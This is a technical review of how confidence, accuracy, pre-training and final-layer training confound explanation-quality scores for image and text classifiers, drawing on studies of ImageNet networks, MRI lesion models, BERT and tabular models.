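The study covered 12 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, with architectures from 2012 to 2018. Five were standard networks. Another five had the same architectures but went through adversarial training, which uses images with small alterations chosen to cause mistakes. These networks are called robust because they withstand such alterations better, but they are less accurate on ordinary photographs. The last two were versions of ResNet-50 trained on a mixture of ordinary and altered images.

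Nourelahi and colleagues ran nine explainers on these networks. Three use gradients, two use a late layer of the network (CAM and Grad-CAM), and four alter the image and measure the effect on the output. For each architecture, they chose 2,000 images that both the standard and the robust version labelled correctly. They also drew 2,000 images at random. Both sets excluded photographs with several marked objects or with an object that filled more than half the picture.

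Two of their four scores depend directly on the network's output. Insertion reveals the image in order of importance, and its counterpart Deletion blanks it out in the same order. Each time, the score is the area under the curve

$$\text{score} = \int_0^1 p(t)\,dt$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability of the target class after a share $t$ of the pixels has changed. A good heat map should make the probability rise quickly under Insertion and fall quickly under Deletion, so high values are good for Insertion and low values for Deletion.

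These averages cover the jointly correct images, and Insertion and Deletion are averaged over the eight explainers that work on every network. Accuracy is for ImageNet as a whole.

| Architecture | Training | Accuracy | Confidence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Standard | 56.6% | 0.79 | 0.582 | 0.074 |
| | Robust | 39.8% | 0.41 | 0.333 | 0.030 |
| GoogLeNet | Standard | 69.8% | 0.78 | 0.632 | 0.073 |
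| | Robust | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.428 | 0.051 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.2% | 0.89 | 0.727 | 0.108 |
| | Robust | 56.3% | 0.56 | 0.496 | 0.057 |
| DenseNet-161 | Standard | 77.1% | 0.90 | 0.780 | 0.135 |
| | Robust | 66.1% | 0.66 | 0.579 | 0.054 |
| MobileNet-v2 | Standard | 71.9% | 0.87 | 0.611 | 0.086 |
| | Robust | 50.4% | 0.41 | 0.338 | 0.034 |

For every architecture, the standard version scores better on Insertion and the robust version scores better on Deletion. Differences in confidence are enough to produce this pattern. An Insertion curve ends at the network's confidence in the full image, and a Deletion curve starts there. If one network's probabilities are all 0.6 times another's, the areas under both curves shrink by the same factor, which worsens the Insertion score and improves the Deletion score. The rank correlation between a network's mean confidence and its mean Deletion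 score was 0.88. The rank correlation between Insertion and Deletion was 0.86, although a good heat map should score high on Insertion and low on Deletion.

Dividing each score by the network's mean confidence roughly corrects for differences in confidence. For ResNet-50, the corrected Insertion score is 0.82 for the standard version and 0.89 for the robust one. The robust version now leads on Insertion for all five architectures, though only narrowly for DenseNet-161, and on Deletion for four of the five. The standard networks therefore led on Insertion mostly because they were more confident. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either score to compare models with dissimilar confidence.

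The other two scores compare the heat map with a box that people drew around the object. One is the hit rate, and the other measures whether a box fitted to the bright region overlaps the human one by more than half. On these scores, the standard and robust networks differed significantly only for the gradient-based explainers. With the plain gradient, the hit rate was 65% for the standard ResNet-50 and 86% for the robust one. With Grad-CAM, it was 92% for both.

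Nearly all scores were lower on random images than on jointly correct ones, but most comparisons came out the same way. The standard ResNet-50 led on Insertion by 0.24 on random images and by 0.23 on jointly correct ones, so the restriction barely changed the gap. The exception is the hit rate of explainers that alter the image, such as RISE. With RISE, the standard AlexNet led the robust one by 18 percentage points on random images but by only 1 point on jointly correct ones. The 18-point gap probably came from the robust network's many wrong predictions, which the restriction removes.

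These results show that equally correct models can still differ greatly in confidence, and that this difference will then appear in some popular scores as a difference in explanation quality. They don't show which features the networks used, since photographs have no planted mask.

Top-n precision, mass accuracy and the EMD score are safer in this respect, because multiplying a whole heat map by a constant doesn't change them. In a two-class task, let $z$ be the classifier's log-odds for the predicted class and $p$ its confidence. The gradient of the confidence with respect to pixel $x_i$ is

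$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.56 and 0.01 at 0.99, so the more confident classifier's heat map is about 25 times fainter. All three scores stay the same because every pixel is dimmed by the same factor. Confidence can still matter indirectly, for instance if a classifier's confidence is low because it detected only one lesion.

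### Equally good models with different features

A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform about equally well on the same task. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ is the accuracy of the best model and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance, the set is

$$R_\varepsilon = \{f : \mathrm{Acc}(f) \ge \mathrm{Acc}^* - \varepsilon\}$$

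A theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features are redundant, equally accurate models can have faithful explanations that contradict each other. Suppose two laboratory tests measure the same substance equally well, each with its own random error, and a model relies mostly on the first test. Swapping the two values before they enter the model gives another model that is exactly as accurate on average but relies mostly on the second test. Both models will be right for most patients, and for all those patients a faithful explainer ranks the tests in opposite orders for the two models. The theorem also covers random training procedures that have no built-in preference for either feature, which can produce models of both kinds. It does not establish how often such contradictions occur in practice.

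In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in the random choices made during training: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or which units were temporarily switched off (dropout). They used three tabular datasets and two image datasets. Within each pool, they kept networks whose accuracy was within 0.1 to 3 percentage points of the best, and compared the heat maps of two networks only where both predicted the same class. They measured the share of top-ranked features that the two heat maps had in common.

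On tabular data, different starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap, while different data order or dropout left the explanations more alike. On images, the differences were smaller. Apicella and colleagues suggest that the network architecture may explain this, or that long lists of pixels are more likely to overlap by chance. The second suggestion is doubtful, because two random rankings share on average a tenth of their top 10%, however many features there are. The experiment also used different kinds of network for tabular data and images, so it can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

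These comparisons are close to what a jointly correct set provides, because the networks have similar accuracy and give the same answer on the same input, though that answer could be wrong. They show that heat maps still vary under these conditions, even among networks of one architecture. Apicella and colleagues add that a low overlap does not conclusively prove that two networks work differently, because the explainer may also cause it.

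The same pools show that the set of samples every model gets right can be small even when the models have similar accuracies. On CIFAR-10, the networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. Yet in some Rashomon sets, at least two networks disagreed on about half of the test images, so all the networks could be right on no more than the other half.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared five models on 24 tabular datasets. Four combine many decision trees, and the fifth is logistic regression, a linear model. On average, all five agreed on 68.3% of the test cases, and the comparison used only those cases. The rank correlation between two models' importance scores was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the linear one.

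Here too the models only have to make the same prediction, so the cases compared include some that all five got wrong. These make up at most 17.3% of all cases, which is the average error rate of the most accurate model. All five were therefore right on at least 51% of all cases, or three quarters of those compared.

In 200 cases from the income dataset, a tree model and the linear model made the same prediction but relied on different features. The tree model relied mainly on marital status, family relationship and occupation, and the linear model on education, sex and age. These features are correlated, so they are probably redundant in the same way as the lesions. Someone auditing for sex discrimination in these cases could reach opposite conclusions about the two models.

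Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model, but the explainer also differed between model types. The study used an exact, tree-specific version of SHAP for the tree models and a version based on random sampling for the linear model. With LIME as the explainer on five of the datasets, the gap between the two correlations shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. The study's evidence against training randomness as a cause is probably weak. Retraining an XGBoost tree model with a new random seed left the importance scores perfectly correlated, but XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the new seed probably produced the same model. When two neural networks of the same kind agreed on a prediction, their importance scores had a correlation below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons, compared with 10.0% for two tree models. The study is good evidence that models can agree on a prediction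 and still differ in their explanations, but weaker evidence about the cause.

A fixed mask can hide such differences. If one classifier uses the first lesion and another uses an equally large second one, a perfect explainer gets the same top-n precision and mass accuracy on both. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues object to fixed masks for this reason in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026). If several models agree on an input and only one explanation is accepted for it, the benchmark rewards explainers for giving the same explanation for every model.

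Rawal and colleagues propose a score that doesn't require masking features. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone, and checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for the original case. In their tests on models built to deceive explainers, the explanation that named the feature the model actually used always scored higher. But if two features are near copies of each other, either one predicts the model's output, so an explanation that names the wrong one would score just as well.

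### Similar heat maps from different models

Differences between classifiers can also disappear before any scoring takes place, if the explainer responds more to the image than to the classifier. *Feature salience* tests this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a pale, translucent watermark. In one training set, the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was informative. In another it was on half of each, and in a third on none. The study trained 25 convolutional networks per setting, five on each of five random splits of the data, and tested them on all three kinds of data. The table gives the AUC:

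| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: on half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| On half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks learned different things. Those trained with the informative watermark did best where it stayed informative and 13 points worse where it did not. Those trained with the uninformative watermark did about equally well everywhere.

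The heat maps hardly reflect this. The study used five explainers to produce them for every test image, with and without the watermark. The ratio of the average importance of the watermark's pixels to that of all pixels was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent, whichever way the network had been trained. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in this ratio, depending on the explainer. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

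In another test, the researchers reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information, and the retrained networks performed about as well as before. Yet two explainers, Gradient SHAP and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. The researchers conclude that salience, meaning brightness and sharp edges, influences the importance scores far more than what a network has learned does.

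Some of the importance given to the watermark may still be faithful. Networks trained without watermarks lost up to five points when watermarks appeared in the test images, so the watermark affected their output. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark may have used it as a suppressor. The strongest evidence against faithfulness comes from the images without a watermark. Because the watermark was always in the same place, its absence was as useful as its presence to networks trained with the informative watermark, but the importance of that area still dropped to the average.

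The experiment used only one type of network and the explainers' default settings, and it did not control how much information the animals themselves carried. The heat maps also come from all test images, including misclassified ones. The experiment can therefore show that these explainers may give similar heat maps for networks that learned different things, but not how large the effect is on images that all the networks classify correctly.

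The same effect could raise scores in benchmarks with planted features. The artificial lesions are brighter than the tissue around them, and *Feature salience* gives such lesions as an example of masks that may inflate explainers' scores. An explainer that tends to highlight bright patches would mark all the lesions, regardless of which ones the classifier used.

A jointly correct set contains the same images for every model, so the salience of the lesions can't by itself make one model score higher than another, though it can make them score alike. A difference in scores on this set is therefore some evidence that the models differ, or that the explainer works differently on them, but a tie is weak evidence that they use the same features.

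## Comparing models with different pre-training

Classifiers with different pre-training start fine-tuning with different internal features, and much of that difference may remain afterward. So two of them may compute their answers differently even if they use the same pixels.

The MRI study by Oliveira and colleagues is the most direct test of how this affects explanation scores. All their classifiers use VGG-16, an image network with five blocks of convolutional layers, each followed by a pooling layer that shrinks the image. They started some classifiers from the standard VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started the others from a VGG-16 they had trained on 24,924 brain slices without lesions to tell whether a slice came from a woman or a man.

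They then fine-tuned both networks to distinguish regular from irregular lesions, using slices from other people. They used five depths of fine-tuning. At the shallowest, called 1conv, they trained only the layers up to the first pooling layer and froze the rest. At 2conv they trained up to the second pooling layer, and so on until they trained the whole network. For each starting point and depth, they trained with 15 random seeds and kept the models with the highest test accuracy (three according to the text, five according to the figures).

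They ran seven explainers on these models and scored the heat maps by top-n precision. For comparison, they scored two edge filters and a VGG-16 with random weights, which had 50% accuracy. Several explainers, including Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), gave the lesions more importance than the rest of the brain even in the untrained network. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues suggest that this is because lesions are brighter than the surrounding tissue (*Benchmark data to study the influence of pre-training on explanation performance*, 2023, an earlier version of the study with a detailed supplement).

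### Which models the 2,371 slices belong to

The explanation scores come from 2,371 of the 2,500 test slices, which, according to the study, all models classified correctly. The restriction removed only about 5% of the test set, so the objection that images every model gets right are unusually easy is much weaker here than in a benchmark that loses half its images.

But the 1conv models could not all have classified all 2,371 slices correctly. Those with ImageNet pre-training had an average accuracy of 74.9%, so a typical one was right on about 1,873 slices. It must have misclassified at least 498 of the 2,371, or 21%. A typical 1conv model with MRI pre-training, at 80.6% accuracy, must have misclassified at least 15%. Oliveira and colleagues probably used only the deeper models to choose the slices.

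The comparison at 1conv therefore mixes explanations of correct and incorrect predictions, in different proportions for the two kinds of pre-training. From 2conv onwards, the restriction can work as intended. Every model used to define the set must have classified at least 94.8% of the test slices correctly.

### More accurate, but with worse explanations

At 2conv, the ImageNet models were more accurate than the MRI models, yet their heat maps scored lower with all seven explainers. ImageNet pre-training also led to considerably worse scores at other depths with Deconvolution and, to some extent, with Guided Backpropagation. Fine-tuning more layers generally improved the scores, though for some explainers they levelled off or fell slightly at 4conv.

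The higher accuracy of the ImageNet models can't explain their lower scores if accuracy tends to raise scores:

1. Suppose that, other things being equal, a more accurate classifier gets a higher explanation score.
2. At 2conv, the ImageNet models are more accurate.
3. If accuracy were the only relevant difference, they would score higher.
4. They score lower, so something else must lower their scores by more than accuracy raises them.

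For example, suppose the ImageNet models score 0.10 lower even though they are 3 percentage points more accurate and each point adds 0.01 to the score. Accuracy then raises their score by 0.03, so the other causes lower it by 0.13. Correcting for accuracy makes the gap larger, whereas correcting for an ordinary confounder would normally shrink it.

The argument depends on the first premise. If the ImageNet models were more accurate because they had learned to judge a slice from its one clearest lesion, that would both raise their accuracy and lower their top-n precision. Oliveira and colleagues have evidence for the premise, but it comes from comparing different depths of fine-tuning, not from raising accuracy while keeping everything else the same.

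At 1conv the argument doesn't apply at all. There the ImageNet models were nearly six points less accurate than the MRI models, so lower accuracy may well be part of the reason for their lower scores. (This also contradicts the study's own statement that ImageNet models were consistently more accurate.)

### Matching the models at about 90% accuracy

Even on the shared slices, explanation scores rose with model accuracy. Oliveira and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two for each explainer and each kind of pre-training, and almost all were above 0.9.

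These correlations are less impressive than they look. Each one seems to compare averages for the five depths, and the 1conv models are far less accurate than the others. For example, if the accuracies at the five depths were 75%, 96%, 97%, 98% and 99%, and the explanation scores were 0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the correlation would be 0.93, but only because of the first model. Without it, the correlation would be −0.45. Depth is also a problem, because a network with more layers fine-tuned may get better heat maps for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

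Still, the correlations were a good reason to add a second control. For every depth except 1conv, where no model was accurate enough, Oliveira and colleagues chose models with a test accuracy close to 90%. The supplement lists three models per cell, with these average accuracies and learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights):

| Depth | ImageNet accuracy | MRI accuracy | ImageNet learning rate | MRI learning rate |
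|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1conv (not matched) | 74.9% | 80.6% | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| 2conv | 88.7% | 89.8% | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| 3conv | 89.4% | 87.8% | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| 4conv | 88.8% | 88.1% | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| All layers | 89.3% | 89.4% | 0.004 | 0.010 |

From 2conv onwards, the averages differ by at most 1.6 points, and neither group is consistently ahead. However, the MRI models had higher explanation scores with every explainer. Their heat maps were about as good as those of the best MRI models, while the ImageNet models' heat maps were much worse than those of the best ImageNet models, whose accuracy was close to 100%.

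The matched comparison is most informative at the greater depths. The ImageNet models were more accurate there in the first comparison, which could have hidden worse explanations. With accuracy matched, their explanations were worse for every explainer, not just for Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation.

However, matching lowered accuracy by about ten points for the ImageNet models, probably more than for the MRI models, so unusually poor ImageNet runs may account for part of the gap.

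The MRI models also had a learning rate about two to four times as high at every depth. A higher rate usually moves the weights further from their pre-trained values, so the MRI models may have lost more of their original features during fine-tuning. Their explanations could be better because their pre-training was closer to the task or because less of it remained. Comparing models at equal accuracy can't separate these two causes, but it might if the comparison also equalised the learning rates or measured how far the weights had moved.

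Oliveira and colleagues also found that the quality of individual heat maps varied widely within each group, from very good to very poor even for accurate models. A reliable difference in the averages is therefore little help to a doctor deciding whether to trust a particular heat map.

### Different pixels, or features the explainer misreads

Both controls account only for whether the models' answers are right. The ImageNet models may have lower scores because they use different pixels from the MRI models, for instance fewer of the lesions or more of the surrounding tissue. Or they may use the same pixels, but through internal features that the explainers handle badly.

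Oliveira and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind. A network trained on ImageNet has learned features for recognising cats, dogs and other things that are not in brain scans. If these features remain after fine-tuning, they seem to interfere with explainers that propagate signals backwards from the output to the pixels.

A toy network shows how this could happen. It has one lesion pixel $x_1$, two background pixels $x_2$ and $x_3$, and the output

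$$z = 2h_1 + h_2 - h_3 + h_4$$

with the internal features

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1), \quad h_2 = h_3 = \max(0, x_2), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_3 - 1)$$

Suppose $h_2$, $h_3$ and $h_4$ are left over from pre-training. For an image with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0.5$, the features $h_2$ and $h_3$ cancel out, and $h_4$ is switched off because $x_3$ is below 1. Small changes to the background pixels don't affect the output, so it depends only on the lesion.

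The explainer Saliency uses the exact gradient. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals during the backward pass, so its result no longer reflects that $h_3$ cancels $h_2$. Deconvolution also discards negative signals, and it lets positive signals pass through features that were switched off.

| Explainer | Lesion pixel $x_1$ | Background pixel $x_2$ | Background pixel $x_3$ | Mass accuracy |
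|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Deconvolution | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

This is the same order as in the MRI study, where ImageNet pre-training worsened Deconvolution's explanations the most and Guided Backpropagation's to a lesser extent. The lower scores in the toy example are due entirely to the explanation methods, because the network does not use the background.

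The toy example can't explain why Saliency also scored lower for the ImageNet models at 2conv. Perhaps those models really responded to the background. Most of their layers were still frozen, and filters learned from photographs may react to the folds and edges of brain tissue. The ImageNet models' heat maps also generally showed more of the brain's structure, which fits this explanation.

An explainer that only alters the image, such as RISE or LIME, would help to distinguish between the two possible causes. All seven explainers in the study propagate signals backwards, so their agreement is not seven independent pieces of evidence. If the ImageNet models scored as well as the MRI models with RISE or LIME, their leftover features probably caused the lower scores in the study. If they still scored lower, they more likely used different pixels, although altered images can cause problems of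 their own.

Oliveira and colleagues also conclude that their findings challenge the popular view that the first layers of an image network learn simple patterns useful in any domain. I doubt that the 1conv and 2conv results support this. The description implies that these settings adapt the layers nearest the image. If so, the first layers could change while the later ones were frozen, and poor explanations would be evidence about the later layers.

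The study covers only one architecture and has only one pre-trained network of each kind. The 15 seeds vary the fine-tuning, but all the ImageNet models start from the same weights, and so do all the MRI models. The two pre-training datasets differ in number of images and classes as well as subject matter. The results are good evidence that these two sets of weights lead to different explanation scores, but weaker evidence that pre-training on medical images is better in general.

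### Identical predictions, very different heat maps

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, found a way to change the explanation score without changing any prediction. They took an image network with finished pre-training, froze it, and trained only a new final layer on top, called a probe. The probe computes one number per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the frozen features. The softmax function turns the logits $y_c$ into probabilities:

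$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. Adding the same set of weights to every class therefore doesn't change any prediction.

Suppose a probe has one feature for dogs and one for cats, and both equal 1 in an image that shows a dog next to a cat. The dog logit has weights (1, 0) and the cat logit has weights (0, 1). Adding (0, 3) to both weight vectors gives (1, 3) and (0, 4). Both logits rise from 1 to 4, so the probabilities stay at one half each. But an explainer that multiplies each feature by its weight gives the dog feature 100% of the importance for "dog" before the change and only 25% afterwards.

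Gairola and colleagues built such a pair of probes and explained both with LRP. They scored the heat maps with the grid pointing game, which arranges images of different classes in a grid and measures the share of positive importance that falls on the image of the class being explained. This works like mass accuracy with one cell as the mask. One probe scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%. In the three-by-three grids of their main tests, spreading importance evenly would score 11.1%.

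The two probes have the same accuracy, the same errors and the same confidence on every image, so their jointly correct set is also each probe's own-correct set. They also respond in the same way to any change in the pixels, so their predictions cannot depend on different pixels. Restricting the images or matching accuracy therefore could not remove any of the gap.

LRP is not necessarily wrong here, because it explains the logit of one class, and the logits of the two probes differ. But a prediction depends only on the differences between logits, so importance shared by all classes is irrelevant to it. In the example above, explaining the difference between the dog and cat logits would give the same result for both probes.

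The same problem may affect the MRI study. Oliveira and colleagues trained with the standard cross-entropy loss, which depends on the logits only through these probabilities. If they explained the logit of one class, as is common, a leftover ImageNet feature that raised both logits equally would appear in the heat map without affecting the choice between regular and irregular.

### Changing only the loss of the final layer

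Probes trained in the ordinary way also show large differences. Gairola and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with binary cross-entropy, which treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. With binary cross-entropy, raising all the logits together raises the predicted probability of the wrong classes and increases the loss, so training discourages it.

They tried both losses on ResNet-50 networks with different kinds of pre-training. Three of these, MoCov2, BYOL and DINO, are self-supervised, which means that the network learns from images without labels, for example by producing similar features for two altered versions of the same photograph. The table gives the results on ImageNet, with LRP as the explainer:

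| Pre-training | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, binary cross-entropy | Grid score, cross-entropy | Grid score, binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCov2 | 67.5% | 66.9% | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 70.1% | 69.3% | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 71.2% | 70.6% | 52% | 92% |
| Supervised (with labels) | 75.5% | 75.6% | 9% | 32% |

The new loss changed accuracy by less than one point and raised the grid scores by 18 to 40 points. It also changed how the kinds of pre-training compare. With cross-entropy, the three self-supervised networks score within four points of each other, so they would probably look equal on a benchmark. With binary cross-entropy, DINO leads BYOL by 26 points, even though each frozen network is the same under both losses.

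For these scores, Gairola and colleagues built 500 grids for each model from the images it classified correctly with the most confidence, so the models were tested on different images rather than on a set they all got right. The difference in images probably isn't the main reason for the improvement, because LRP also improved on a second score, the share of positive importance inside a box around the object, which was averaged over the whole ImageNet validation set.

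They conclude that the training of the final layer matters much more than the choice of pre-training. The table supports this for the self-supervised networks under cross-entropy, but not for the supervised network, which trails DINO by 43 points with one loss and 60 with the other. Both gaps are larger than any effect of the loss. The conclusion fits B-cos networks better, whose architecture is designed to make their calculations easy to explain. The new loss raised the grid score of a supervised B-cos network from 15% to 87%, and the scores of the three self-supervised ones from 43–48% to 71–81%.

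Gairola and colleagues also replaced the single-layer probe with one of two or three layers. With B-cos layers, accuracy and grid scores mostly rose together. For DINO explained with Integrated Gradients, a three-layer probe raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1% and the grid score from 70% to 89%. Ordinary layers also raised accuracy, but the grid scores often fell. Since the scores could rise or fall with higher accuracy depending on the type of layer, a correction that adjusted them by a fixed amount per point of accuracy would be wrong for at least one type.

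### Sentences that differ only in gender

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) study how explanation scores for language models change as fine-tuning replaces more of what a model learned in pre-training. They collected 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular classic books and wrote female, male and non-binary versions of each. In "She touches the heart of her Aunt", for example, "she", "her" and "Aunt" become "he", "his" and "Uncle" in the male version and "they", "their" and "Parent's Sibling" in the non-binary one. The classifier has to identify the version, and the mask contains the words that change.

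In a second dataset, they changed only the words that refer to the grammatical subject, so the aunt remains an aunt in all three versions. This task is harder because the classifier has to work out which gendered words refer to the subject.

The three versions make this an unusually clean test because every other word appears equally often in all three classes. "Kitchen", for example, carries no information about the label, even if women are in the kitchen more often in the original books. But BERT, the language model in the study, learned from ordinary text and may still associate the word with women.

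Wilming and colleagues trained four variants of BERT and, for comparison, a small model with one attention layer and no pre-training. Attention layers combine information from different words, and embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model.

| Model | What they trained | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-C | Classification layer only | 0.01 |
| BERT-CE | Classification layer, and new embeddings from scratch | 0.0001 |
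| BERT-CEf | Classification layer, and the existing embeddings | 0.01 |
| BERT-CEfAf | Classification layer, existing embeddings and attention layers | 0.000005 |
| One-layer attention model | Everything, from scratch | 0.01 |

They trained each model five times and adjusted the learning rates to bring the models to a similar accuracy. They then used mass accuracy to score the explanations, but only for correctly classified sentences. Including the misclassified ones lowered the average score of every explainer.

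On the dataset with all gendered words changed, BERT-CE and BERT-CEf scored higher than BERT-C and BERT-CEfAf, and mass accuracy was often above 0.25. On the harder dataset, most explainers stayed below 0.25, and Wilming and colleagues found no reliable trend across the variants. They infer that BERT's embeddings contain a lot of gender bias and that updating them improves the explanations.

The models had similar accuracy and the scored predictions were correct, so classifier errors can't easily explain the difference. A model using fewer of the gendered words can't explain it either, because that wouldn't lower mass accuracy. The explanations for BERT-C and BERT-CEfAf must have given more importance to words outside the mask.

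Those words may really have influenced the models. If "kitchen" pushes BERT towards "female" in all three versions of a sentence, a faithful explainer should highlight it, even if the model is still right because "he" pushes harder the other way. Wilming and colleagues found some independent evidence of bias in the predictions. The models gave somewhat different output probabilities for male and female sentences, and the difference shrank as the researchers trained more layers.

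The explanation scores don't follow the same pattern. BERT-CEfAf had the most layers trained of the four BERT variants, yet it scored lower than the two in which only the embeddings and classification layer changed. This counts against the study's summary that explanation scores clearly depend on the number of fine-tuned layers. BERT-CEfAf may have scored lower because its learning rate was 2,000 times lower than BERT-CEf's, which could have kept its embeddings close to their pre-trained values. How much the weights change may matter more than the number of layers trained, as it may in the MRI study.

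The one-layer model had much better explanations than any version of BERT. Wilming and colleagues point out that it can't have inherited any gender bias from pre-training. But it is far smaller, with 64 numbers per word instead of 768, and explainers may work better on a shallow network. Training a full-sized BERT from scratch on the same sentences would separate the effect of pre-training from that of size, although 3,864 sentences may be too few to train it.

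### Whether a ranking of explainers carries over

Pre-training does not appear to affect all explainers equally, so a ranking made on one model may not apply to others. Wilming and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients was the best explainer for all versions of BERT, while Input×Gradient was the best for the one-layer model. On the harder dataset, Input×Gradient was little better than random importance scores when applied to BERT.

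That change could be due to the architecture, but Gairola and colleagues have results in which the architecture and the loss stay the same. These are grid scores for ResNet-50 with a single-layer probe and binary cross-entropy:

| Pre-training | LRP | Integrated Gradients | ScoreCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCov2 | 80% | 69% | 54% |
| BYOL | 66% | 83% | 41% |
| DINO | 92% | 70% | 56% |

LRP is the best explainer for MoCov2 and DINO, and Integrated Gradients is the best for BYOL. ScoreCAM, which weights a late layer's activation maps by their effect on the output, ranks last for all three, so the ranking is partly consistent across models.

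The results differ again for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with attention layers. Switching to binary cross-entropy raised the grid score of one explainer made for transformers by 4 to 16 points, and the scores of two others, attention rollout and ViT-CX, by 0.4 to 5.3 points.

Each column of the ResNet-50 table compares pre-training schemes under one explainer. DINO scores 26 points higher than BYOL with LRP but 13 points lower with Integrated Gradients. Because the gap changes direction with the explainer, the model alone can't determine it. The explainer alone can't either, because it is the same for both models within each column. These scores come from each model's own images, but the same reasoning applies to a jointly correct set, where the images are also the same.

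When every model classifies the samples correctly, a gap between pre-training schemes reflects the combination of model and explainer, not the explainer alone. The MRI study's finding that still holds under this interpretation is that seven explainers that propagate signals backwards produced heat maps with lower top-n precision for VGG-16 at 2conv when it had been pre-trained on ImageNet. It is still unknown whether the ImageNet models also relied on the wrong parts of the slice.

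## Other controls and when each is enough

The MRI study restricted its comparison to correct answers and then matched the models' accuracy, but still couldn't show which pixels the models used. Several other methods control for differences between classifiers, each by holding something different fixed. Most need more models, more computing or specially made data.

### Matching models by accuracy

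Accuracy matching equalises how many images the models get right, but not which ones. If one model fails on slices with faint lesions and the other on slices with small lesions, they can classify the same number of images correctly, but those images will include different kinds of slice. Researchers should therefore still compare matched models on the images that both get right.

The main drawback is having to train enough models to find a match, and the matched models may be unusual runs, as they may have been in the MRI study. Matching at several levels of accuracy makes it less likely that a few odd runs determine the result. Reporting how far each chosen model is from the average for its method also helps.

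Even models trained in the same way can reach the same accuracy with different features. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, trained three copies of a classifier to tell whether the person in a photograph is smiling. They ran Grad-CAM on each and recorded how often the brightest point of the heat map fell on the mouth or the nose:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Hit rate, mouth | Hit rate, nose |
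|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% |

If the mouth were the mask, Grad-CAM would look good on A and useless on B. Bang and colleagues conclude that the three classifiers use different parts of the face, but their only evidence is the heat maps. They did not cover the mouth to see whether A's predictions changed.

### Training many models across accuracy bands

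With enough models, researchers can measure how explanation scores vary across a range of accuracies. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, a study of how business researchers use explainers, did this on 81 simulated datasets of 5,000 cases each. The datasets differed in the number of features, the strength of their correlations, and the number of nonlinear terms and interactions in the true formula. For each dataset, the study trained models with different settings and amounts of training data until it had three in each of four accuracy bands (70–75%, 75–80%, 80–85% and 85–90%), for a total of 972 models.

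The study scored the direction of effects by how often changing a feature moved its importance in the same direction as the true outcome. For SHAP, the increase per 0.05 of accuracy mentioned earlier adds up to about 0.31 from the lowest band to the highest.

Comparisons within a band hold accuracy nearly fixed, and the slope across bands shows roughly how much a gap in accuracy could affect the score. If one group of classifiers were 3 points more accurate than another on such data, the slope would predict a lead of about 0.06 in the score, so a lead of 0.20 would need another cause. But a model can be in the lowest band because it had too little training data or because its settings were bad, and these may affect explanations differently. The slope is also specific to one score, one explainer and one kind of data. Gairola and colleagues sometimes found lower scores at higher accuracy.

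The bands don't control which features a model uses either. The business study took the ten best models for each dataset, all within 3 points of each other in accuracy, and ranked each model's features by SHAP importance. A feature's rank typically varied across the models by about a tenth of the number of features. But in one dataset with 20 features, one feature ranked first for one model and eleventh for another.

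The study then tested whether agreement between the ten models was a sign of good explanations. Across datasets, agreement between their SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with how close the rankings were to the truth, while agreement between their predictions had a correlation of only 0.09. Both kinds of agreement correlated only weakly with getting the direction of effects right (0.33 and 0.34). A jointly correct set guarantees only that the models' predictions agree, so a benchmark should also check whether their heat maps agree.

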